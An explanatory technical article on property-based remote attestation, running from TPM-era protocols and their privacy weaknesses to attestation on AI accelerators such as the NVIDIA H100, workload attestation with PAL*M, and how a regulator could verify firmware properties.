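The specifications for PCs no longer require TPMs to support DAA. Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) sets out which features a PC's TPM must have. According to its change history, version 1.05 made TPM2_Commit, ECDAA and the elliptic curve designed for ECDAA optional. Trusted Computing Group's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2025), which is used for the related security certification, followed in September 2021 by making ECDAA an optional package. A new PC therefore might not support a protocol that relies on TPM2_Commit.

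Neither change history includes a reason. Weak demand for anonymity is one possible explanation. Another is that researchers found better attacks on pairing-friendly curves in 2016, which reduced the estimated security of 256-bit curves like the one ECDAA uses.

Why TPMs never acquired a command for committing to their registers is also largely a matter of inference. The designers documented one obstacle. Chen and colleagues wrote in 2006 that it was difficult in practice to determine or compare the properties that a configuration enforces, and in 2008 they still listed finding meaningful properties as future work. Chip makers had little reason to add the command without certifiers who could do this, and its absence left certifiers with few platforms to serve. Companies that check only their own machines also have no use for the command.

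Changing configurations remained a problem. *Brave New Trusted Boot World*, a 2022 blog post about starting Linux securely, called it unrealistic to tie applications' secrets to exact register values on general-purpose systems. Later that year, systemd, the software that manages start-up on most Linux distributions, added support for signed policies of the kind described above. A distribution can sign the expected register values for each new release, and the TPM then unlocks the encrypted disk under any of those releases. This let ordinary PCs use Sadeghi and Stüble's idea of sealing data to something more stable than an exact configuration, although the purpose here is to protect the owner's data, not to hide the configuration from a verifier.

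## What can a verifier still learn, and what can it not be sure of?

A correct property-based protocol reveals only that the platform's configuration belongs to a certain set. In the 2008 protocol, this set is the candidate list. In the 2006 protocol, it contains every configuration with a public certificate for the property. A verifier that asks about several sets can combine the answers. *On privacy of property-based remote attestation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2009) concluded that such attestation does not intrinsically keep a configuration private, and presented three methods that a malicious verifier could use to analyse the configuration.

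### Narrowing the list with repeated queries

Suppose a platform runs configuration 4 and passes three attestations in a row, each against a different list:

| Candidate list | Configurations still possible |
|---|---|
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| {3, 4, 5, 6} | 3, 4 |
| {2, 4, 6} | 4 |

Each proof perfectly hides which configuration on its list the platform is running, but only configuration 4 is on all three lists, so a verifier can identify it by combining the proofs. A failed attestation also gives information, because a platform that cannot attest to a list must be running a configuration that is not on it. By halving the possibilities with each query, a verifier could find one configuration among 1,000 in about ten queries.

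Chen and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2008 and suggested that a platform refuse lists that are too short and adopt a privacy policy against repeated queries with different lists. A minimum length alone would not have helped here, since every list has at least three entries. The platform has to keep a record of earlier lists and refuse a new one that would leave too few possibilities. If at least three possibilities had to remain, it would refuse the second list. The limit would also have to cover all verifiers together, because they could share their results. Using one fixed list for everyone is simpler, but that list still has to change when new software comes out.

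*Attestation in Trusted Computing* (Lee-Thorp, 2010) describes how a verifier can get around any minimum list length. The verifier lists one real configuration and fills the other entries with random numbers. A platform that passes then reveals exactly which configuration it runs, even if the list has 100 entries. The verifier can repeat this for each configuration it knows. The platform could count only the entries it recognises, for example from hashes that vendors publish. But it would then need its own catalogue of configurations, and the verifier could still pad the list with obsolete versions that nobody runs.

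### When most machines run the same version

Even an honest list gives little privacy if one entry is far more common than the others. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. If p_i is the share of machines that run version i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i · log2 p_i

Suppose a list has six versions. If all six are equally common, the entropy is log2 6, or about 2.6 bits. If 90% of machines run one version and 2% run each of the other five, it is only about 0.7 bits:

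H = −(0.9 · log2 0.9 + 5 · 0.02 · log2 0.02) = 0.14 + 0.56 = 0.70

If 90% of machines run the same one of the six versions on the list, a verifier that always guesses that version is right 90% of the time, compared with 17% if all six are equally common. Chen and colleagues define privacy by comparing an attacker's success with that of a random guess, so this verifier has an advantage of 73 percentage points without attacking anything. Their definition therefore makes sense only if every entry is equally likely. The protocol does guarantee that the verifier learns nothing from the attestation except that the configuration is on the list.

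That fact can matter a great deal to the owner of a rare version. If the verifier leaves the common version off the list, a platform that passes must run one of the other five, so the probability of each rises from 2% to 20%. An attacker looking for a flaw in a particular rare version would then have far fewer machines to try.

### Properties, withdrawn configurations and device identity

Properties can narrow down the possible configurations, just as lists can. If configurations 1 to 4 have a certificate for "debug access is off" and 3 to 6 have one for "stored data is encrypted", a platform that attests to both properties is running configuration 3 or 4. If only one configuration has a property, attesting to that property reveals the configuration.

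Lee-Thorp adds that a set of properties can serve as an identifier. Ten independent properties, each shared by half of all machines, give 1,024 combinations. A verifier could use the combination to link a machine's transactions, possibly for longer than with an exact configuration, because the properties are meant to stay the same after updates. Verifiers can reduce this risk by accepting one widely shared property profile instead of asking for a long list of properties.

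A verifier can also use the list of withdrawn configurations to narrow down which configuration a platform runs. The 2006 protocol by Chen and colleagues lets the prover and verifier negotiate this list. If configurations 1 to 6 have the property and the verifier lists 1, 2 and 3 as withdrawn, a platform that passes runs 4, 5 or 6, and a platform that refuses to answer probably runs 1, 2 or 3. A platform could insist on a list signed by the certifier, which would stop the verifier from choosing the entries. Even then, a platform that fails on the day of a withdrawal and passes the next day was probably running a withdrawn version.

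To combine answers, the verifier has to know that they came from the same machine. A user who logs in to the same account each time reveals this, even if the TPM signs with Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA). The certificate for a TPM's permanent key states the type of TPM, so a verifier that sees this certificate may be able to rule out firmware for other models. Ordinary network traffic can also reveal the operating system. Chen and colleagues mention nmap, which identifies operating systems from how they respond on a network, and treat this kind of leak as outside the scope of their protocol.

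### What a property certificate proves

The verifier also cannot be sure that the platform has the property. A valid property certificate proves only that the certifier signed it. As Imamura notes, it does not show that anyone inspected the code. A certificate from a careful evaluator passes the same cryptographic checks as one from a certifier that signs whatever it receives.

Lee-Thorp doubted that anyone would want to be a certifier, arguing that property certificates move the work of checking configurations from the verifier to the certifier without reducing it. The certifier would take on significant cost and liability for no apparent business benefit. It also couldn't know in advance which configurations people would use, and it would have to keep up with frequent releases from many distributors.

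Publishers that certify their own software avoid some of these difficulties. The Linux distributions that sign expected register values for each release have a reason to do the work and know what they are releasing. But their signatures only confirm that the software is an official release, so the verifier still has to trust the publisher about how the software behaves. Newer designs also rely on an authority. In *PAL*M* (2026), which applies property attestation to generative AI models, the verifier gets the reference values for a property from a trusted authority.

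Lee-Thorp argued that a further problem makes property-based attestation "fundamentally incompatible" with TPM attestation. A verifier can choose which registers a TPM report covers, so a certifier would have to predict the choice from 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible selections of the 24 registers. But the certifier can state in the certificate which registers the property depends on. TPM 2.0 policies already specify the registers they check.

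The objection that certified components may not be safe together is harder to answer. According to Nagarajan and Varadharajan, in *Modelling Dynamic Trust with Property Based Attestation in Trusted Platforms*, a certifier may install, test and certify a component on its own system, but the component may lose the certified property on another machine because of the other software there. Its hash stays the same, so the certificate still matches. Certifying whole configurations avoids this problem but requires far more certificates.

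Nagarajan and Varadharajan proposed that verifiers keep score. A verifier records its past experiences of a property on a platform as positive, negative or uncertain, and converts them into an opinion made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Eight positive experiences, one negative and one uncertain give (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Suppose the opinion about a second property is (0.9, 0, 0.1). The opinion that the platform has both is calculated as follows:

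- belief: 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.72
- disbelief: 0.1 + 0 − 0.1 · 0 = 0.10
- uncertainty: 0.8 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.18

The verifier also tracks how much it trusts the certifier and how reliable the platform's measurements have been. When a property fails, it uses this record to decide what to blame. If it trusts the certifier but has found the measurements out of date before, it trusts the measurements less.

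The scores depend on the verifier finding out later whether the platform had the property. This may be possible if a service visibly fails, but a platform that secretly leaks data could build up a good record. The verifier also has to recognise each platform across attestations, which conflicts with unlinkability.

### Properties that are hard to define

Even if a certifier is honest and competent, it may be unclear what it should check. Lee-Thorp called the definition of a property "somewhat nebulous", since the early papers' examples ranged from the absence of certain vulnerabilities to built-in measures for enforcing privacy laws.

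A certifier can check software for known vulnerabilities, but the result may be out of date the next day. Whether software conforms to a privacy law may depend on how its owner uses it, which a verifier cannot learn from a hash. The property "debug access is off" is precise enough to test, but a verifier learns little from it about whether the rest of the machine is secure. The protection profile by Löhr and colleagues defines a broad property in detail, but a verifier has to read the profile and accept its assumptions.

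### Changes after the software has loaded

Even a perfect certifier's certificate applies only to the software that the platform measured. Suppose the toy PC starts on 1 March with register value 743, and on 10 March an attacker exploits a bug in the running kernel to turn on debug access. On 20 March, the TPM signs a fresh nonce together with 743, and the PC passes. The nonce proves that the signature is new, but the measurement is 19 days old. Nagarajan and Varadharajan point out that this gap grows on stable systems, which can run for a long time without restarting.

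Linux can reduce the gap with its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which measures programs and other files as the system opens them, logs each measurement, and extends a TPM register with it. As Imamura explains, a verifier can use the log to reject particular files, such as library versions with severe vulnerabilities. But an attack that arrives over the network can change a program in memory without opening a new file. Lee-Thorp also notes that IMA does not record when a program stops, so a verifier cannot tell from the log what is running at the time of attestation.

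BIND, another system that Lee-Thorp analysed, measures a small piece of code immediately before it runs. The programmer marks where the critical code begins and ends, and a secure kernel does the rest:

1. It checks the signature on the input data.
2. It measures the code and the input.
3. It isolates the process from other software and lets the code run.
4. It has the TPM sign the output together with the measurement.

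If the output becomes the input of another such step, the next kernel checks the signature before continuing. The last signature therefore covers the whole chain, and checking it takes the same work however long the chain is. The verifier still has to trust the secure kernel, which needs its own attestation. If the critical code calls other functions, BIND has to measure those too or its attestation is incomplete.

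*Flicker* (McCune, Parno and colleagues, 2008) runs sensitive code in isolation, which reduces the other software that the verifier has to trust to as few as 250 lines of code, even if the firmware and operating system are malicious. It can attest to the sensitive code and its inputs and outputs. Neither BIND nor Flicker attests to the state of the whole machine, but an isolated routine could perhaps read the debug setting at the moment of attestation, if the hardware let it do so reliably.

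### Checking behaviour with a trusted virtual machine

Semantic remote attestation, which Haldar and colleagues proposed in 2004, relies on code analysis and code control instead of a certifier. A trusted virtual machine on the prover runs programs in a portable format such as Java bytecode. This format preserves structural information that is hard to recover from ordinary machine code, so the virtual machine can analyse a program before running it. The virtual machine can also monitor the program as it runs.

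Haldar and colleagues modified a Java virtual machine and tested it with a simplified version of Gnutella, a file-sharing network. Computers on the network accepted each other's messages without checking them, so an attacker could direct a flood of traffic at a victim by falsely announcing that the victim had popular files. The verifier sent the virtual machine a small program that confirmed that each address announcement contained the sender's real address and that the sender had every file it offered. Sending 5,000 messages and receiving the replies took between 9.5 and 10.2 seconds both with and without the checks.

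The second test used a project that searches for large prime numbers on volunteers' computers. The server sent each computer a test of its speed and the accuracy of its sine and cosine functions. The server could then choose suitable work for that computer and estimate how reliable its answers would be, whichever version of the program the volunteer used.

The virtual machine and its standard libraries still need ordinary attestation by hash. Haldar and colleagues had no trusted hardware, so the certificates in their prototype relied on the operating system. They acknowledged that few existing analyses covered properties that matter to a remote server, because most were designed to protect a computer from the programs it downloads. Lee-Thorp gives the example of Java's bytecode verifier, which proves only that a program obeys the rules of the language.

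Letting the verifier supply the tests creates another privacy risk, because a test could calculate the program's hash and send it back, which would amount to binary attestation. Haldar and colleagues let the prover's security policy restrict what tests can do, and it would have to block such tests.

### Proof-carrying code

With proof-carrying code, the developer attaches a mathematical proof that the program has a certain property, for example that it never accesses memory outside its own area. The recipient checks the proof against the machine code before running the program. Because a false proof fails this check, the recipient doesn't have to trust the developer or a certifier. In 2006, Chen and colleagues hoped that this and similar methods might eventually make the trusted third party unnecessary.

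Imamura identifies two obstacles. The recipient cannot check the proof without the code, so a vendor cannot use this method to prove properties of software that it keeps secret from the verifier. The method also covers only properties that the proof's logic can express, such as memory safety.

### Auditing secret source code inside a TEE

In October 2026, Imamura proposed attestable audit for proprietary software. It replaces the certifier with a public program that audits the developer's source code inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) and reports the verdict. A second public program, based on Hugenroth and colleagues' 2025 design for attestable builds, compiles the same source code inside a TEE. The verifier sees neither the source code nor the compiled program.

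A TEE's attestation report has a field that the program inside can fill with data of its choice. The hardware signs this field together with the program's measurement, so the report shows which program produced the data. The builder uses the field to link hashes of the source code and build settings to the measurement of the finished program. The auditor links the same two hashes to the audit settings and the verdict. The procedure has seven steps:

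1. The developer runs the source code through the builder and the auditor and receives a certificate from each.
2. The developer installs the finished program on the platform that will attest.
3. The developer sends both certificates to the verifier.
4. The platform attests to the measurement of the program it is running in the ordinary way.
5. The verifier calculates the builder's expected measurement from its public release and checks the build certificate.
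6. It checks the audit certificate in the same way.
7. It confirms that both certificates contain the same source and build-settings hashes, and that the measurement in the build certificate matches the one from step 4.

Suppose the source code's hash is 518 and the finished program's measurement is 743. If a developer audited this source code but built a different version with a backdoor, whose hash is 519, the two certificates would contain different source hashes and step 7 would fail. Step 7 would also fail if the developer built the audited version but ran another program, because the platform would not report 743.

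The audit can use a formal proof, which shows that the code meets a stated specification under stated assumptions. It can also use fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically generated inputs and shows only that no failure occurred during the test. The developer can also give the auditor a secret proof, similar to one in proof-carrying code, which the auditor can check without revealing. Imamura considers ordinary zero-knowledge proofs impractical for such audits because their overhead grows with the complexity of the computation. A TEE can run existing tools almost unchanged and adds only a constant-factor overhead.

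Attestable audit reveals which version a platform runs. The verifier receives the measurement, 743, and can recognise the same program on another machine or notice when it changes. The 2006 and 2008 protocols hide the measurement but require somebody to inspect each configuration. The two approaches might work together if the auditor issued certificates of the 2006 type, which a platform could use without revealing its measurement. The verifier would then need evidence that the signing key had never left the auditor's TEE.

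### What the prototype covered

Imamura built the auditor with Intel SGX, a TEE that isolates a single program, and ran it on a virtual machine in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The auditor checks a Python script's syntax and scans the script with Bandit, a tool that looks for security problems. It writes its verdict and the script's hash to a file, and SGX signs a report containing the file's hash.

The experiment shows that existing audit tools can run inside a TEE and generate an audit certificate, which covers half of step 1. The prototype did not include the attestable builder or the link between a certificate and a running program that step 7 requires. The signed data also left out the audit settings and the hash of the build settings, both of which the full design includes.

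### Limits of attestable audit

The developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that verifiers specify the audit settings they require. Specifying settings may not be enough if the audit involves chance. Suppose a fuzzing run has a 90% chance of finding a particular flaw. A developer who repeats it 20 times with different random inputs has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of getting at least one run that misses the flaw. The verifier could choose the random inputs itself, but then the developer would need a new audit for each verifier.

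The verifier also has to trust the compiler and the audit tools. Anyone can inspect them because they are public, but a malicious compiler that nobody has noticed could still insert a backdoor when it compiles well-audited source code. Libraries that the program loads while running can change without affecting the program's measurement, so the audit may not cover them and the platform has to attest to them separately. Because step 4 is ordinary attestation, the verifier cannot be sure that nobody has compromised the program since it was measured.

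If the TEE's manufacturer withdraws a vulnerable version of its firmware, certificates issued under that version stop working. The developer has to repeat the build and the audit on an updated machine. Unless the build is reproducible, the new program may have a different measurement, in which case the developer has to install it on every platform.

The scheme depends on the TEE's signing keys staying secret, because anyone who extracts one can forge a verdict for code that no tool has examined. Imamura cites the TEE.fail attack, which extracts keys from current TEEs by tapping the connection between processor and memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. A developer who hosts the auditor has the motive and the physical access to do this. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party, such as a cloud provider, host the builder and the auditor. The verifier then has to trust this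 party to protect the machines, although it no longer has to trust anyone's judgement of the code.

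## Could certified properties replace exact measurements on AI accelerators?

Current AI accelerators attest much like a PC with a TPM. The chip signs a list of measurements, and a checking program compares them with the maker's reference values. NVIDIA's checking program also reports a few properties, including whether debug access is off, but it includes the exact firmware version.

An independent certifier could decide what each firmware version guarantees. The chip would still have to measure its firmware, because a verifier can't rely on a property certificate unless the chip can show that it runs the certified version.

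### What an NVIDIA H100 signs

The H100, a data-centre GPU from 2022, was the first commercial GPU that could work as a TEE. NVIDIA has published few details of how it does this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 study from IBM and Ohio State University, reconstructed the process partly by intercepting messages between the chip and its software. Attestation works as follows:

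1. During manufacturing, NVIDIA burns a unique device identity key into the chip's fuses and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the chip starts, it combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
3. A checking program asks the chip for a report. The chip fills in 64 measurement records, adds data that identify the driver and the VBIOS (the GPU's start-up firmware), and signs everything with the attestation key.
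4. The program checks a chain of five certificates that leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root key. It uses its own copy of the root certificate, so that a compromised driver cannot supply a false one. It also asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate has lost its validity.
5. The program downloads NVIDIA's signed lists of reference values for that driver and that VBIOS, and compares the records with them.

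If a record doesn't match, the program concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. If all the records match, the user can let the GPU start accepting work.

The certificate from step 2 also identifies the firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which documents the checking program's output, lists a test that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the report. Hiding only the measurements would therefore not hide the firmware version.

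The checking program can run in the customer's own virtual machine or as an online service. Intel describes a combined arrangement for GPUs attached to servers that use TDX, its TEE for whole virtual machines. In this arrangement, Intel's and NVIDIA's services work independently, and NVIDIA's checks the GPU. According to a wiki page of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), anyone can query NVIDIA's server for the reference values for a particular GPU driver, VBIOS, network card or switch.

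Newer hardware, including NVIDIA's NVLink 6 switch chip and ConnectX-9 network card and AMD's MI350 accelerators, uses DICE, a Trusted Computing Group standard under which a device's keys depend on its firmware, as they do on the H100. Version 5.0 of NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, released in March 2026, covers the switch chip and network card. AMD advertises secure boot and attestation for the MI350.

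### The properties NVIDIA already reports

NVIDIA's verifier turns the chip's report into a list of claims. One claim gives the debug status as "enabled" or "disabled", another shows whether secure boot is on, and a third shows whether the measurements match the reference values. The list also includes the driver version, the VBIOS version, the hardware model and a device identifier.

This is close to the online translation service that Sadeghi and Stüble described in 2004. A regulator who only wants to know whether debug access is off can read that one claim without maintaining reference values. But NVIDIA certifies its own product, and the regulator also receives the exact versions.

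Exact matching has already caused problems on Hopper GPUs, the generation that includes the H100. These GPUs can permanently disable a faulty memory channel and keep working. The repair changes the chip's measurements, and NVIDIA warned that drivers before version 550.127.05 do not recognise the change as legitimate, so a repaired GPU could fail attestation even though nobody had tampered with it. A certificate covering only the records relevant to a property could have remained valid after the repair, provided the certifier had established that memory repairs cannot affect that property.

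NVIDIA's reference manifest for its network products is a step in this direction because it includes only measurements that affect device security. NVIDIA's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists what each measurement on the ConnectX-8 network card covers and whether the manifest includes it. The first entry is the firmware version, so a verifier using the manifest still matches an exact version.

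### What governance proposals want chips to prove

Debug status matters to an overseer mainly because someone with debug access might be able to falsify everything else the chip reports. Governance proposals call for chips to prove more than their debug status. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses verifying how much computing power a developer used for training, how it configured its cluster, and where the cluster is. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a tamper-resistant enclosure containing a processor that monitors the accelerator and checks that its use complies with agreed rules. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would require location verification on advanced chips before export.

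A certificate for a firmware version can support all of these claims, but it can fully establish none of them.

| What the overseer wants to know | What a firmware certificate can establish | What else the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Debug access is off | The firmware keeps it off | Assurance that nobody has changed the setting or exploited a bug since start-up |
| The chip is in a permitted country | The firmware answers location challenges honestly | Timed replies to servers in known places |
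| Training stayed below a limit | The firmware counts operations correctly | The count itself, from every chip in the cluster |
| The chip enforces agreed rules | The rule-checking firmware is an approved version | Evidence that the enclosure is intact |

Verifying a chip's location takes both a timing check and a certificate for its firmware. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a chip answers a server's nonce within 10 milliseconds, it is within 1,500 kilometres of the server, allowing for the round trip. This holds whatever firmware the chip runs, as long as its signing key has not left it. The certificate is needed to rule out firmware that would give the key away or sign on behalf of a chip elsewhere.

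### The old roles in present standards

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues (2023), is the IETF's general architecture for remote attestation. It separates the "Verifier", which compares the measurements, from the "Relying Party", which acts on the result. In the early designs, "verifier" instead means the party that wants the answer, even when a proxy compares the measurements.

| Role in the early designs | Name in RFC 9334 | Who fills it for an NVIDIA GPU |
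|---|---|---|
| Prover | Attester | The GPU and the virtual machine that uses it |
| Proxy or translation service | Verifier | NVIDIA's online service or a local program |
| Verifier | Relying Party | The customer, or potentially a regulator |
| Source of reference values | Reference Value Provider | NVIDIA |
| Certifier | Endorser | NVIDIA, though an outside body could join it |

An Endorser signs statements about a device that the device cannot prove by itself. The IETF's format for such statements is the Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM). According to NVIDIA, a CoRIM file contains one or more modules of claims about a device's hardware and firmware, and the publisher can sign the file.

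CoRIM can express the property certificates of 2004 almost directly. Besides reference values, it supports conditional endorsements, which add a claim only if the device's measurements match a stated condition. For the toy PC, an endorsement could add the claim "debug access is off" if the register holds 743. The format has a built-in flag for debug mode.

A conditional endorsement contains the measurement in readable form, so whoever applies it sees the configuration. The CoRIM format also doesn't specify who should judge the firmware. NVIDIA distributes its own reference values for network products in CoRIM files that follow draft 06 of the specification.

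### Outside reviewers under S.A.F.E.

The nearest thing to an independent certifier for accelerator firmware is S.A.F.E. (Security Appraisal Framework and Enablement), which Microsoft and Google set up in 2023 with the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. *OCP-SAFE, a systematic hardware security appraisal framework* (Bryankel, 2023), written for Microsoft, explains that individual cloud companies had often paid for their own audits and kept the results to themselves, so other customers did not benefit.

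Kondziela, Dragusin and Anderson (2025), in *OCP S.A.F.E. How-to*, describe the procedure as the security firm NCC Group carries it out. The reviewer first agrees on a threat model with the device's maker, who supplies internal documents, circuit diagrams and access to engineers. The review itself has up to three scopes, each building on the one before:

- Scope 1 looks for vulnerabilities that could compromise a single component, for example by examining the source code that handles commands.
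- Scope 2 covers interactions between components. In one device, NCC Group found unclear trust boundaries between the main system and a new TEE, so that one could be used to attack the other.
- Scope 3 covers physical attacks. In a recent test, NCC Group showed that it was plausible to bypass a chip's secure boot by deliberately causing faults in it.

A regulator would probably need all three, because the operator it is checking has the accelerators in its own building. For Scope 3, IOActive (2026), another reviewing firm, recommends examining the hardware design code as well as testing the finished chip.

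The maker receives a detailed confidential report and can fix the problems before a retest. If the maker asks, the reviewer then signs a short report for publication. Outsiders get some assurance about secret source code without seeing it. An audit inside a TEE would provide this without relying on the reviewer's discretion.

Unlike a property certificate, a S.A.F.E. report doesn't state whether the firmware has a given property. Kondziela and colleagues stress that nobody passes or fails a review, and that makers can publish reports with unresolved issues, so somebody has to translate the report into a property. A regulator could, for example, define the property as "an approved firm has reviewed this firmware under all three scopes and found no serious issue that remains open". This definition is precise, but it describes the review more than the firmware. A certifier could then certify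 that property without repeating the review.

Accelerator makers have participated unevenly. When the Open Compute Project announced the programme, it named AMD, SK Hynix and Intel as participants. Bryankel reported that AMD was among the first to prototype a published short report, for its MI300X accelerators, and that Intel planned a demonstration for platform firmware. Neither the Open Compute Project nor Bryankel named NVIDIA as a participant.

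An outside review of NVIDIA's firmware would be valuable, because researchers can't settle some basic questions without NVIDIA's help. Gu and colleagues tried to read every control register that an H100 exposes to its host. With confidential computing on, 99.78% of the fields returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. They could not tell what most registers do, because NVIDIA does not document them. They also found that the chip and its driver encrypt the contents of their commands, but the host can read much of the accompanying data. A certifier asked to confirm that "the host cannot observe the GPU" would have to refuse or narrow the property considerably.

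### Letting the firmware record its own settings

In *Empowering Data Centers for Next Generation Trusted Computing*, Dhar and colleagues at Huawei and ETH Zurich applied property-based attestation to accelerators. Unlike the critics of 2004, they wanted to protect cloud customers from a provider that might load dangerous settings onto an accelerator. They did not aim to keep the firmware secret.

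In one design, firmware checks a setting during start-up and extends a register with one of two preset values. For example, it extends register 23 with a value beginning b2 if the debug port is closed, or one beginning f5 if the port is open. Every firmware version uses the same two values, so an update that keeps the port closed does not change this entry.

Dhar and colleagues call their extension "hierarchical-PBA". The firmware records several properties one after another in the same register, and the possible results form a tree. Suppose the toy presets are 178 for a closed debug port and 245 for an open one, followed by 310 if the firmware has partitioned the cache between users and 520 if it has not. With the toy hash and a register that starts at 0, the first step gives 178 or 245, and the second step gives one of four leaves:

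| Debug port | Cache | Register after the first step | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | Partitioned | 178 | 896 |
| Closed | Not partitioned | 178 | 106 |
| Open | Partitioned | 245 | 375 |
| Open | Not partitioned | 245 | 585 |

A verifier that requires both protections accepts only 896, while one that requires only the debug port protection also accepts 106. The hardware vendor supplies the list of acceptable values.

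Each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of leaves. The paper's example accelerator has seven such properties, which makes 128 leaves. A verifier that requires three specific properties would have to accept 16 of them. It could avoid keeping this list by asking for the settings and recomputing the register, as verifiers do with a TPM's measurement log. It would have to do this anyway if the chain of properties began with the verifier's fresh challenge, as Dhar and colleagues suggest, because the final value would then be different every time.

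The greater difficulty is that the firmware reports its own properties. Malicious firmware could leave the debug port open, extend the register with 178 and produce the same result as honest firmware. The verifier can rule this out only by checking the firmware in the ordinary way. The paper's example report therefore contains not only the properties but also the device's identifier, its firmware version and a separate signed statement about the firmware.

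The design therefore supplements exact measurement but cannot replace it. The added information is useful because one firmware version can run with the debug port open or closed, and the firmware's hash is the same either way. A certifier could examine the code once and confirm that it records the port's true state. The register would then show that state on each chip.

Dhar and colleagues report overheads of 0.42% to 8% on AI workloads, measured mostly on a simulated Huawei Ascend accelerator. These figures cover encryption, memory isolation and clearing memory after use, and none of them isolates the property step. Extending a register a few times at start-up should add very little overhead by comparison.

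### Properties of a workload

*PAL*M* uses "property attestation" for statements about what somebody did with a chip. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues built it for companies that must show a regulator or customer how they trained or tested a model, without handing over the model or the data. A typical statement is that the company produced a certain model by fine-tuning another on a certain dataset.

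The prototype runs in a virtual machine protected by Intel TDX, with an NVIDIA H100 attached:

1. Someone requests an operation, such as fine-tuning, and supplies a challenge.
2. A program in the protected virtual machine loads the model and data, hashes them and runs the operation, using the GPU for the heavy computation.
3. The program hashes the output and obtains an attestation from the GPU.
4. The processor signs the hashes together with the challenge and a measurement of the virtual machine.
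5. The verifier checks the signatures, compares the platform's measurements with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA, and compares the other hashes with values from an authority it trusts.

Training data can be too large for protected memory, so it stays on an ordinary disk, where the machine's owner could alter it after the program has hashed it. PAL*M therefore hashes each record as it is used. Training software reads records in random order, which would change an ordinary running hash, so PAL*M hashes each record together with its position in the dataset and multiplies the results modulo a large prime. If three records give 5, 7 and 9 and the prime is 23, the product is 5 · 7 · 9 mod 23 = 16 in any order. A swapped or altered record would change one of the factors.

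The PAL*M paper claims an overhead below 11% for common operations, but its tables show slightly more for two of them. Those percentages are shares of the total running time with PAL*M, so the increase over the running time without it is larger. All rows in this table except training and preprocessing use Llama-3.1-8B, and any dataset stays on disk.

| Operation | Time without PAL*M | Time with PAL*M | Overhead as a share of total time | Increase over time without PAL*M |
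|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training GPT-2 | 401.2 min | 425.0 min | 5.6% | 5.9% |
| Fine-tuning | 258.1 min | 261.7 min | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Testing on a multiple-choice benchmark | 7.8 min | 8.8 min | 11.2% | 12.6% |
| Answering 50 prompts | 227.0 s | 256.2 s | 11.4% | 12.8% |
| Answering one prompt | 14.5 s | 43.3 s | 66.4% | 198% |
| Preprocessing a dataset | 236.1 s | 378.6 s | 37.6% | 60.4% |

Most of the time spent answering a single prompt goes to hashing, which takes 27 seconds, while the attestation itself takes less than one second. Fifty prompts need hardly any more hashing than one, so the relative overhead falls quickly as a session gets longer. The comparison leaves out the overhead of TDX, which was running in both cases.

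A property of a chip and a property of a workload need different certificates. If a firmware version keeps debug access off, one certificate covers every chip that runs it, whatever the customer does with the chip. A statement about fine-tuning covers only one run on particular data, so the next run needs a new attestation. PAL*M keeps the model and data confidential but shows the verifier the exact measurements of the virtual machine and GPU, which the early property-based protocols aimed to hide.

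Workload attestation also depends on chip attestation, because the hashes in step 4 can be trusted only if the processor and GPU are genuine and run sound firmware. A certified chip property could replace the comparison with Intel's and NVIDIA's reference values in step 5 without changing the rest of PAL*M.

PAL*M proves that an accelerator performed an operation, but not that it did nothing else, so an overseer can't use this proof alone to verify that a company ran no forbidden workload. To rule out a secret training run, the firmware or some other device would have to account for all of the chip's computing time. PAL*M also assumes that nobody physically attacks the hardware, which is doubtful when the company under inspection owns the machines.

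### One regulator and 10,000 accelerators

Suppose a regulator wants monthly proof that debug access is off on 10,000 accelerators of one model. On 1 March, they run six firmware versions:

| Version | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| 1 | 200 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 3 | 500 |
| 4 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 3,000 |
| 6 | 5,000 |

With exact measurements, the regulator needs reference values for six firmware versions. Even if all 64 records differed in every version, it would need only 384 hashes, and the maker may publish them anyway. Operators cannot mix their own firmware from hundreds of patches, so the number of configurations does not explode in the way that troubled critics of binary attestation in 2004. Drivers add combinations, but separate reference values for firmware and drivers keep the lists short. With 20 drivers, the regulator would need 26 sets of values to cover the 120 combinations.

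The regulator can't tell from these hashes whether debug access is off. It appoints a certifier so that it doesn't have to take the maker's word or examine six versions of secret firmware itself. The certifier gets access to the source code, examines each version and signs a conditional endorsement for it. Each month, the regulator sends every accelerator a fresh nonce. A checking service verifies the 10,000 signed reports, finds the endorsement for each version and returns an answer for each accelerator. The certifier's work depends on the number of versions, so it would be the same for a million accelerators.

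On 1 April, the maker releases version 7 with its reference values, and operators install it on 2,000 of the accelerators that ran version 6. The certifier, like a S.A.F.E. reviewer, can concentrate on the differences from the last version, but it still needs three weeks to examine them. The 2,000 updated accelerators cannot prove the property until 22 April.

If version 7 fixes a serious flaw, this delay makes the patched accelerators fail while the vulnerable ones pass. The maker could avoid this by giving the certifier the new version three weeks before release, though customers would wait longer for the fix. The regulator could also accept the maker's signature on a new version for 30 days while the certifier does its work, but it would then rely on the maker alone for a month after every update.

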